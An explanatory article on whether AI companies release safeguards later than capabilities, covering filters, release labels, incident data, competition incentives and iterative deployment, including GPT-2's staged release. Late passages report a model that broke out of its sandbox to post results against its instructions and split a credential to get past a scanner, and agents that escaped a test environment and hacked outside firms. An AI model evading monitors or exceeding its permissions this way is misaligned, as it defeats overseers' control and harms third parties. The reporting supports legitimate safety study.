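# Release practices for safety features and capability features at AI companies

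## What counts as a safety feature, and how AI products are released

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems release two broad kinds of feature. A capability feature is a model, tool or setting that lets a system do something new or do an existing task better, such as a stronger language model or a tool that lets a chatbot browse the web. A safeguard, or safety feature, is anything a company adds to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as a filter that blocks instructions for making a nerve agent or a setting that lets parents restrict a teenager's account. People disagree about whether safeguards reach users later than the capabilities they apply to, and whether they come with weaker guarantees or less documentation.

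The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to write, defines a safeguard as "a protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm". The definition doesn't require the measure to work, so a filter that attackers defeat within a day still qualifies. A list of safeguards with their dates can therefore show how a company times its releases, but it is a poor measure of how safe the products are.

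### Where safeguards work

Some safeguards are built into the model itself. Developers can remove hazardous material from the training data, and they can train the model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples of refusals and rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Nearly all leading models go through some training of this kind, but it can be fragile. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, cites research in which further training on a few dozen harmful examples undid a model's refusals.

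A classifier, or filter, is a separate model that reads prompts or outputs and flags or blocks the harmful ones. The easiest kind to set up is an ordinary language model instructed to answer yes or no when asked whether a text is harmful, but running a second large model on every message adds expense and delay. A purpose-built classifier takes longer to develop but runs faster. Developers can also use a probe, a very small classifier that works on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and adds almost no delay. Probes generally need retraining for each new version of the model, so a company that relies on them has to redo this safety work at every launch, though it is often quick.

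Every filter has a threshold for what it blocks. A strict threshold stops harmless requests too, which is called over-blocking, while a loose one lets harmful requests through. Filters can also break. When a filter is down, a system that fails open lets requests through, and a system that fails closed stops them.

Product controls are the settings and limits in the application around the model. Examples are parental controls, approval requests that ask the user to confirm an action, and sandboxes, which are environments that restrict the files and network connections an AI system can reach. These controls matter most for agents, which are systems that take actions such as running code or filling in web forms. An agent reads material that strangers wrote, and some of it may contain a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions hidden in a web page, email or file that the agent wrongly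 follows.

A company can also limit who gets the system. In a staged release, it first gives access to a few people or offers a weaker version, then decides whether to proceed before each further step. A trusted access programme gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions than the public version. In monitoring, staff and automated tools check usage for signs of abuse. Monitoring often detects abuse after it has happened, but it can catch a user who splits a dangerous task into innocent-looking questions across several conversations, a tactic that defeats many filters.

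Developers usually combine several safeguards, a strategy engineers call defence in depth, because no single one is fully reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate.

### Where the line blurs

Some features are both safety features and capability features. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a documentation page for its coding agent Claude Code, describes a tool that isolates the agent's commands from most of the user's files and from the open network. Anthropic presents the tool both as a security measure and as a way to reduce "constant permission prompts" so that the agent can work more freely. The same release limits the damage an agent can do and lets it run longer unsupervised. It also replaces another safeguard, the approval prompt. That may be a good trade, since people who approve dozens of commands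 an hour tend to stop reading them, but it makes it doubtful that the sandbox should be counted as a safety feature.

Trusted access programmes are also both a safety feature and a capability release. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of verified medical researchers who receive a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens, for vaccine work. The vetting is a safeguard for the public, while the programme gives the researchers a new capability.

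Anyone comparing the release dates of safety and capability features has to decide how to classify ambiguous cases, such as sandboxes, before looking at the dates. Otherwise, they could choose the classification that gives the result they want.

### Release stages and what a vendor promises

Software companies label products to tell customers how finished they are. Google Cloud's *And then there were two* (2020) announced that the company was reducing its four launch stages (early access, alpha, beta and general availability) to two, Preview and general availability (GA). Google Cloud describes Preview products as ready for customers to test but not necessarily complete. It makes no technical support commitment for them and, unless it states otherwise, intends them only for test environments. The average Preview lasts about six months. GA products are open to all customers and ready for production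 use, meaning use in a working business.

At GA, a Google Cloud product also comes, where applicable, with a service-level agreement (SLA), a contract term in which the vendor promises a measured level of service and some compensation if it falls short. For Dataflow, a data-processing service, Google Cloud promises at least 99.5% uptime each month, which allows about three and a half hours of downtime in a 30-day month. If downtime exceeds that, the customer's only remedy is financial credits. A similar agreement for a safety filter would cover how much of the time the filter is running, but not how many harmful requests it catches.

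Contracts can add restrictions to an early release label. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* limit customers to evaluation and testing, unless Google agrees otherwise in writing, and forbid them to show the output to third parties. Google's maps business also uses an even earlier label, Experimental, for prototypes that come with no SLA, support obligation or promise of notice before withdrawal.

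Other vendors use similar labels to promise different things. Anthropic's *Features overview* describes beta features as ones the company is still using to gather feedback, and it applies "research preview" to beta features with narrower availability or added constraints. LangChain, which sells tools for building on language models, promises more for its beta features, telling customers they can adopt them in production.

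| Vendor and label | Production use | Other terms in the vendor's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, Preview | Test environments only, unless Google states otherwise | No SLA, no support commitment |
| Google Cloud, GA | Ready | SLA where applicable |
| Anthropic, beta | No guarantee of ongoing production use | May change significantly or end |
| Anthropic, GA | Recommended | Full support, stable versions |
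| LangChain, beta | Suitable for real workflows | SLA varies by feature; interface may change |
| LangChain, GA | Ready | Full support, thorough documentation |

A safeguard in beta at one company may be more mature than one in preview at another, so comparing labels is most reliable within a single vendor. Readers also can't infer from an early label how many people use the product, because a company can open a preview to two hundred testers or to everyone with an account. Some companies release early as a policy, called iterative deployment, because they believe real use shows them what to fix.

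### Three comparisons

The simplest comparison is of dates. Release lag is the date on which a safeguard reached a given stage, minus the date on which the capability reached the same stage. A positive number means that the safeguard came later, and a negative number means that it came first. The condition about the same stage does a lot of work, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a company launches a browsing agent and a filter that protects the agent against prompt injection, on these dates in a single year:

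| | Preview | General availability |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing agent | 1 March | 1 September |
| Prompt-injection filter | 15 April | 1 August |
| Release lag | +45 days | −31 days |

The filter reached preview a month and a half after the agent did, but reached general availability (GA) a month before it. Both comparisons are correct, and which matters more depends on how many people were using the agent in March and April. Comparing different stages produces much larger gaps. A critic who counts from the agent's preview to the filter's GA finds the filter 153 days late, while a company spokesperson who counts from the filter's preview to the agent's GA finds it 139 days early.

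Features at Anthropic can enter at any release stage and skip others, so a filter that goes straight to general availability has no preview date to compare. If an older safeguard already covers a new capability, the lag is negative by months or years and there is no new launch to record.

A lag also does not establish that anyone was harmed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause catastrophe, uses a related idea called control lag. Control lag exists when τ_capability < τ_response, where τ_capability is the usual interval between consequential changes to a deployed system and τ_response is the time the developer needs to assess a change and put an adequate response in place. If a company changed its agent every 30 days but needed 90 days to respond to each change, it would make three changes for every one it had time to address. The paper notes that this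 does not necessarily mean the safeguards have failed, since existing restrictions may cover the change and the company can delay deployment until it is ready. The concern is that changes will repeatedly be released before anyone can assess or contain them.

The next comparison is between the vendor's guarantees for a capability and for its safeguard in force on the same day, covering release stage, uptime, support, and notice before changes. Release dates alone don't show these differences. Suppose the browsing agent is generally available with an SLA, while its filter is still in preview without one. If the agent goes down, the vendor owes the customer credits. If the filter goes down and the system fails open, the agent keeps running without protection, and the vendor has broken no promise.

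Documentation is harder to compare because developers need different facts about each kind of feature. They want instructions and test scores for a new tool, but for a filter they need to know what it blocks, how much it misses and how often it stops harmless requests. The main document for a model is the system card, in which its developer reports on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. "Model card" is an older term that often means a shorter document. Many large developers also publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets the safeguards required for particular dangerous capabilities before release or further development. Bengio and colleagues found that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about safeguards.

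These documents change, too, so a comparison needs the old versions. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of companies' frameworks and checks the differences against the companies' own accounts of what changed. One developer changed its required response to a "high" risk rating from not releasing the model to deploying it with mitigations, and said so in its change log. Other edits can be found only by comparing the texts.

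### Limits of the evidence

Safeguards that developers train into a model are released with it, on the same day as the capability and usually without an entry in the release notes. Leaving them out of a comparison makes companies look slower to release safety features than they are, because these safeguards all have a lag of zero. But counting each one as an on-time release gives the company credit for refusals that may barely work. Internal monitoring poses a similar problem, since a company can switch it on or strengthen it without telling anyone.

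Incident reports over-represent safeguards that arrived late, because a protection that is in place and works usually leaves no event to report. If the protection is missing, somebody may be hurt, journalists write about it, and the company announces a fix, which leaves a public record of a safeguard arriving after the harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path into an incident database as a funnel. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report and judge it to be in scope. A shocking chatbot answer that goes viral in the United States gets through these steps easily, but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably does not.

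The databases are also small and uneven. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. The OECD's monitor, which sorts news stories automatically, held 9,218. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, point out that the AI Incident Database draws almost entirely on English-language media, and that such data reflect how people report incidents more than how often incidents occur. A single entry can also represent one case or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025 about chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and estimated that the twelve represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations.

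Incident counts are also an unreliable way to compare companies' safeguards. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents and companies' filings with the US securities regulator, links OpenAI to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. That total must partly reflect the size of OpenAI's audience and the press attention it gets, since the databases over-represent large, English-speaking firms. The count therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI's safeguards are worse.

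Company announcements are biased in the opposite direction, because a firm has good reason to advertise a protection that ships on launch day and little reason to publish the date of one that was delayed. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how social media companies published promising results from measures against hate speech and misinformation, even though those measures did little to reduce the problem at scale. Without internal records, outsiders can rarely tell when a company is choosing its best results. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in model cards, which the developer's own staff write, and recommends outside audits as a check.

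A lack of disclosure is also ambiguous. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies using only their own disclosures up to the end of 2024. A low score could mean that a company broke its promise, or that it kept the promise but published nothing, which most of the commitments allowed.

Nobody knows how large the biases in incident reports and announcements are, or whether they cancel out. Measuring them would take a full, dated list of capability and safeguard releases, which no company, regulator or researcher has. Legal reporting requirements don't provide one either. As of May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, the few legal duties to report AI incidents were narrow, and the authorities receiving the reports did not have to publish them. Without a full list, nobody can establish whether most safeguards arrive late or on time.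 The firmer evidence comes from single products whose release notes list both safety and capability features with dates.

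## The view that competition makes safeguards trail capabilities

Many critics of AI companies, and some of the companies' own staff, think safeguards arrive late because competition rewards speed. Jan Leike made the best-known complaint of this kind when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He had co-led its Superalignment team, which worked on how people could keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves. In posts that Fortune (2024) reported, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

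Part of the dispute was about computing power. OpenAI had publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to the team, according to Lawfare, but Leike wrote that his staff had been "struggling for compute". The company dissolved the team almost as soon as he and his co-lead, Ilya Sutskever, left. Leike's account is valuable because he could see from the inside how OpenAI divided its resources. But his team did long-term research, so the account is only indirect evidence about when filters or parental controls reach users.

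Watchdogs have made more specific accusations. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI in 2026 of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's own policy required, which OpenAI disputes. Policy critics blame the structure of the market. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls a race for market share and investors' money among a few lightly constrained companies "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws warned of a catastrophe if labs build highly capable systems "before solving problems of alignment and safety". (Alignment means getting a system to behave as its developers intend.)

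### How the argument works

According to this argument, a company can charge more for a model that writes better code, and it can demonstrate the improvement on benchmarks, standard tests that let buyers compare rival models by score. Buyers have far fewer scores for comparing safety filters, and most never notice a filter that works well, though they do notice one that blocks too much.

Much of the benefit of a safeguard goes to people who aren't customers. A filter that stops someone from getting help with a nerve agent protects possible victims who have never paid the company anything. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction, and companies tend to spend too little on things that mostly benefit outsiders. The argument is weaker for safeguards that mainly protect the customer. A business that lets an AI agent read its email has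 good reason to want a filter against prompt injection, and may refuse to buy without one.

Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose two companies with equally good models are each deciding whether to launch now or wait three months for a filter. The table shows one company's profit in millions of dollars, using made-up figures. Here *c* is the amount the company should expect to pay, on average, for harm that results from launching without the filter.

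| | Rival waits | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 100 | 50 |
| Company launches | 130 − *c* | 100 − *c* |

If *c* is 20, the company earns more by launching, whatever the rival does. It earns 110 instead of 100 if the rival waits, and 80 instead of 50 if the rival launches. The rival faces the same choice, so both launch and earn 80 each, although each would have earned 100 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to the wider AI race.

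A higher *c* removes the dilemma. When *c* is above 50, waiting is the better choice whatever the rival does. Between 30 and 50, each company does best by copying the other, so it will wait if it trusts its rival to wait too. In that range, a credible agreement to wait would be enough, even without penalties for breaking it.

*c* stays low because others bear part of the harm. Suppose launching without the filter carries a 2% chance of causing $5 billion in harm, which makes the expected harm $100 million. If the company would pay for only a fifth of that, *c* is 20 and it launches. If courts made it pay for three-fifths, *c* would be 60 and it would wait. People who hold this view expect companies to put effort into safeguards after a scandal, a lawsuit or a new law, since all of these make harm more expensive for the company.

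OpenAI's response to a July 2026 incident fits that pattern. The company's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

Lawsuits don't always have this effect on the rest of the industry. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) describes lawsuits against the chatbot company Character.AI alleging that its bots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Meta later loosened its rules to allow explicit romantic role-play with its chatbots. Apparently, the lawsuits did not make Meta expect to pay much for the same kind of harm.

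### Evidence on effort

Strauss and colleagues also tried to measure where companies put their research effort. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They narrowed these to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, then checking the results with a language model. A language model then sorted these into eight categories, such as alignment, testing, or privacy and security. For most of the analysis, an institution that supplied half of a paper's authors got credit for half a paper.

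The companies' safety papers clustered in alignment and testing, which mostly happen before release. The researchers also searched separately by keyword for topics that matter after release, including misinformation, medical use, persuasion and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact). Only 4% of the companies' papers matched. About six of them dealt with behavioural topics such as persuasion or sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with users), and none dealt with addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots. Only four papers in the whole dataset covered moderation and filtering.

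These numbers support the competition argument less than they appear to. The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, including pure capability work, not just their safety papers. The equivalent figure for universities was 6%, although universities don't compete to sell chatbots. Academics may neglect these topics because they can't get data on how people use the products, but the comparison still suggests that commercial pressure explains little of the gap. Safety also made up a larger share of the companies' output than of the universities', 16% against 12%. Strauss and colleagues partly attribute the neglect to researchers' interest in existential risk, which draws attention to dangers inside the model and away from products.

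Paper counts are also a poor measure of engineering. A company can build and run a good filter without publishing anything about it, and may prefer to keep the details from attackers.

Reports about testing time bear more directly on release dates. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time for new models from months to days, for both staff and outside groups. Some testers had less than a week with its o3 model. OpenAI attributed the change to more efficient testing, some of it automated. That may well be true, but automated tests mostly check for known problems, and a shorter schedule leaves people less time to find unforeseen dangers.

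### What the industry said in 2026

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The blogger Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it had 1,224 signatures by the next day. The signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Leike, who had moved to Anthropic. They wrote that AI research might soon speed up beyond anyone's control as AI systems take over more of it, and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the field, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

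Some signatories directly linked competition to safeguards. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competition rewards whoever is "willing to move fastest and accept the most risk". His colleague Micah Carroll worried that work on reducing risks "may fail to keep up with the pace of development". By one count on the day of publication, signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, though they included many senior people.

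Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make AI's risks more acute and calling for slower progress on capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that in November he outlined a law with provisions including independent audits, government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster.

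Anthropic also adopted its own waiting period, but of only 14 days, roughly a fifth of what Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. In a prisoner's dilemma, one would expect the voluntary wait to be the shorter of the two. Amodei called the 14 days a "first small step" and said the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate and argues that the companies need to stop altogether.

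All of this testimony is about how quickly companies develop models. It is good evidence that people inside the labs feel unable to slow down alone, but it doesn't settle whether products ship without their safeguards, because a company could develop models too fast and still have each filter ready on launch day. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to research inside the company and wouldn't by itself delay a public launch.

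### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Sacks wrote that "big labs can absorb" the fixed costs, while the many businesses that make small custom models cannot. A $5 million audit is trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but would take half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* applies the same argument to open-source models. Their developers often couldn't afford independent testing, so businesses that use these models would have to buy from a company such as Anthropic instead.

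Competition could still be delaying safeguards even if Sacks is right about who would gain from the rules. His objection and the competition argument both assume that AI companies put commercial advantage ahead of the public interest. His objection is a stronger reason to doubt the companies' testimony, because a market leader that would profit from regulation has a motive to describe the market as dangerous. Karpf, who favours regulation, also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it. Leike's statement is harder to attribute to such a motive, since he was criticising his own employer.

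Exempting small developers would also carry risks. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and customise, because the customised versions may have few guardrails.

### Why a company might wait anyway

The best reply to the competition argument is that *c* is already high, even for self-interested companies. A harmful launch can drive away customers, bring lawsuits and end a company's permission to operate. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short in alignment tests. Governments can also intervene before any harm occurs. When Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit long-hidden flaws in widely used software, the Trump administration took on what Axios calls an unprecedented role as gatekeeper to the industry.

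Reputation can work in the same direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's responsible practices. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he writes, the other companies "become much more interested" in the practice, and customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei is describing his own strategy as Anthropic's chief executive, and he gives no figures.

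Mowshowitz makes the stronger claim that all the labs spend far too little on safety work, and that more of it would be "selfishly good" for them because it would increase adoption and sales. If he is right, some safeguards are late because managers have misjudged their own interests, a mistake companies could correct without any agreement or law.

Investors didn't seem to mind a modest delay. Anthropic announced its 14-day wait along with a delay of at least six weeks in starting to train its next model, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning of trading is weak evidence, since the price had recently fallen and investors may have been reacting to something else. But it counts somewhat against the view that competition prevents a company from slowing down at all on its own.

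The reply is less persuasive for some harms than for others. Victims have to trace the harm to a particular product before they can sue, and a court case can take years, while the advantage of launching first may last only months. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over costs it no more than one that would bankrupt it once. Even Amodei rejects the idea that liability alone can ensure safety, in a passage that *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and endorses. He wants regulation as well. The threat of lawsuits and lost sales should work best when the harm is visible, easy to trace and falls on customers, and worst when it is rare and enormous, or spread thinly over many strangers.

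### What the release record should look like

If competition does hold safeguards back, the effects should show up in release dates, contracts and documents.

| | Expected if competition delays safeguards | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Safeguards reach each release stage after the capability, with longer lags when they mainly protect outsiders | Companies launch safeguards first, or hold back products until they are ready, without legal pressure |
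| Guarantees | Vendors promise uptime and support for the capability while its filter stays in preview or fails open | Vendors give the filter the same terms, or better ones |
| Documentation | Benchmark scores appear at launch, but figures on missed attacks and over-blocking come later or never | Companies publish both on launch day in similar detail |

A positive release lag would not by itself prove that competition delays safeguards. Engineers can't fully test a filter for a tool that doesn't exist yet, so even a company with no rivals might release some safeguards late. Competition is a better explanation when a company already had a workable safeguard and launched without it, or when a long-missing safeguard appeared within weeks of a lawsuit without any technical advance. If competition is the cause, the lag should also be longer in markets where rivals are close behind.

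Documentation is harder to use as a test of this view because the fear of lawsuits can give a company a reason to add safeguards but also discourage it from writing down how they fail. Strauss and colleagues call secrecy about deployed systems "an economically rational response to litigation risk and competitive pressure", since detailed logs can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation. A company with no close competitor might therefore publish just as little, and a model card released weeks after its model could reflect lawyers' caution as much as haste to launch.

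## The view that early, labelled release is how safeguards improve

According to OpenAI, safeguards can also arrive after launch because developers can't build them properly until people are using the product. This is the case for iterative deployment. OpenAI's early 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of AI progress. In a "discontinuous world", AI systems solve toy problems until one suddenly transforms everything. Developers can only practise for that moment, so it makes sense to treat today's weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. In a "continuous world", each system is somewhat more useful than the last, and developers make the next one safe by studying how people use the current one. OpenAI used to hold the first view and now holds the second, in which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

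OpenAI also tests models before launch, and it expects that some future systems will be too risky for general release. It might limit those systems to trusted users, or release only the tools that the AI has developed.

Anthropic makes a shorter version of the same case in a help page, *Our Approach to User Safety*. It says that launching products in open beta lets it "experiment, iterate and hear your feedback". It also lists its filters, admits that they "are not failsafe", and asks users to report mistakes.

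### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI first released a model in steps in 2019, with GPT-2, a language model that could write about a page of fairly coherent text. Its largest version had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February but published only a version 8% of the size, fearing that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months, but it didn't promise to release the larger versions.

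In May the company switched to a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time.

| 2019 | Largest public version (parameters) | Share of full size | OpenAI's reasoning or findings at that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Full model might help people produce fake news, spam and abuse |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Much less risky than the full model, and many others could already build one like it |
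| August | 774 million | 50% | Readers found GPT-2's articles almost as credible as real ones; more than five groups had replicated the model |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Text only slightly more credible than the previous version's; no strong evidence of misuse |

Before the May step, OpenAI considered how easily different people could get coherent text from each version, how soon others would publish something similar, and whether anyone was already misusing the smaller version. It also shared the unreleased versions with outside partners, and said it had four by August. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could use it. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect GPT-2's writing after someone had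 customised the model.

Some of the results were worrying. In one group of readers at Cornell, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for articles from the New York Times, though a person had chosen some of the better samples, as a propagandist would. After the Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing, it produced propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In August OpenAI estimated that a detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate in real use, but in November its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text.

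OpenAI released the full model anyway. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no instances of it. The Cornell researchers had also asked people to rate the text's credibility out of 10, and the full model scored 6.91, against 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. OpenAI cited the small increase over the August version as a reason to release the full model. The increase from the May version to the August version, which OpenAI had already released, was more than three times as large.

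Most critics at the time thought OpenAI was being too cautious. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, called the February announcement a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar of Nvidia argued that withholding the model hurt students and academics with few resources but would do little to stop malicious people from copying it. The EFF, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had let journalists try the full model before academics and had published a list of dangers without a rigorous risk assessment. It also rejected OpenAI's comparison with responsible disclosure, in which security researchers keep a flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it. No vendor could fix the public's tendency to believe fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for publication.

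Hugh Zhang gave the most developed argument for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang argued that governments have to restrict destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, but that deceptive ones, such as Photoshop, lose most of their power once people know about them. Zhang's example was that doctored photographs fool fewer people now than in Stalin's time. Zhang would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, challenged the assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

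Others valued staged release more as a precedent than as protection. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that it did little good for a model so easy to replicate, but might give later projects an approach to copy. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, gave much the same reason for doing it, saying that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that somebody had to create them if none existed.

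People still disagree about what the GPT-2 release showed. In a 2025 post, OpenAI described its handling of the model as the outsized caution suited to a world where AI advances in sudden leaps. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led the company's policy research, accused it of rewriting history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and that nobody had based it on a belief in sudden leaps. Brundage's account fits the record from May 2019 onwards, but it fits the February decision less well because OpenAI had not yet announced any further steps.

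### ChatGPT as a research preview

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". OpenAI (2022) described it as the latest step in iterative deployment and said that lessons from earlier models had shaped its safeguards. A separate filter warned about or blocked some unsafe content, and the company expected it to have "some false negatives and positives for now". Users could report harmful answers and the filter's mistakes, and a feedback contest offered prizes of up to $500 in credits. On the opening screens for new users, reproduced in *Appendix 2 – ChatGPT Disclaimers*, OpenAI said it wanted outside feedback to make its systems safer, warned of incorrect or offensive output, and said that ChatGPT "is not intended to give advice".

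OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 nine months after a small one, but ChatGPT had more than a million users within five days and passed 100 million in January 2023. OpenAI said in the launch post that ChatGPT would be free during the preview, but gave no date or test for ending it. In February, the company began selling a $20 monthly subscription with faster responses and access at busy times, while keeping a free version (*Introducing ChatGPT Plus*).

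The preview label, which in 2022 had come with a warning not to rely on the product for advice, then became routine. OpenAI later launched GPT-4.5 as a research preview too, and when the words disappeared from the product, at least one user asked whether that meant the model was finished. In November 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-6.2 Astra "in preview" in two products, Work and Codex, while describing it as a model for complex professional work.

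### What real use can teach

The argument for early release depends partly on how rare the worst failures are. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a chatbot fails dangerously in one conversation in 100,000. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations with it have only about a 10% chance of seeing the failure. If the public then holds a million conversations a day, the failure will happen about ten times a day. Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already thought of, and the public will use the chatbot in ways they did not anticipate.

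OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a detailed example. The company let some staff use a new model that could work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's rules called for posting results to GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted them to GitHub. In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later, so the whole credential never passed through the scanner.

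OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and the company judged the misses to be minor. OpenAI then restored limited access.

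The example supports the claim that use reveals failures that tests miss, though OpenAI chose it and gave no figures for the improvement. It is weaker support for early public release, because the company learned all of this from its own staff. The lessons were also incomplete. OpenAI published the account in July 2026, the same month as the Hugging Face attack.

Filters need real traffic for a different reason. Imagine a filter that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. In a test on 500 requests of each kind, it blocks 475 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones, so 98% of its blocks are correct. In real use, perhaps one request in a thousand is harmful. Out of a million requests, the filter would block 950 harmful ones and 19,980 harmless ones, so about 95% of its blocks would be mistakes. The developers could predict how many blocks would be mistakes if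 they guessed the share of harmful requests correctly, but they would still need real requests to learn who is being blocked, such as nurses asking about overdoses. OpenAI had a similar experience with its new monitor, which it deliberately made strict at first and then adjusted to interrupt people less often.

The case for early, labelled release was stronger in 2022 than it is now. A company with an established chatbot can run a new filter silently on existing conversations, record what it would have blocked, and fix the worst mistakes before launch. The case is stronger for a new kind of product, such as the first agent to fill in web forms, because no suitable traffic exists yet.

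Supporters also say that society adapts better to a series of small changes than to one large one. Zhang's point about Photoshop supports this, since people can't learn to distrust fake text until they have seen some. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the approach works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time, but doubted that OpenAI's future releases would be so similar. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to humanity, objected that gradual rollouts can expose the public to harmful behaviour before developers have dealt with it, and called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public".

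OpenAI could reply that every new technology involves some experimenting on the public, and that holding a model back until it is much stronger would make the eventual experiment larger. That is persuasive if the model will be released anyway, but it is not a reason to include everyone in the first release.

### Time, measurement and the power to stop

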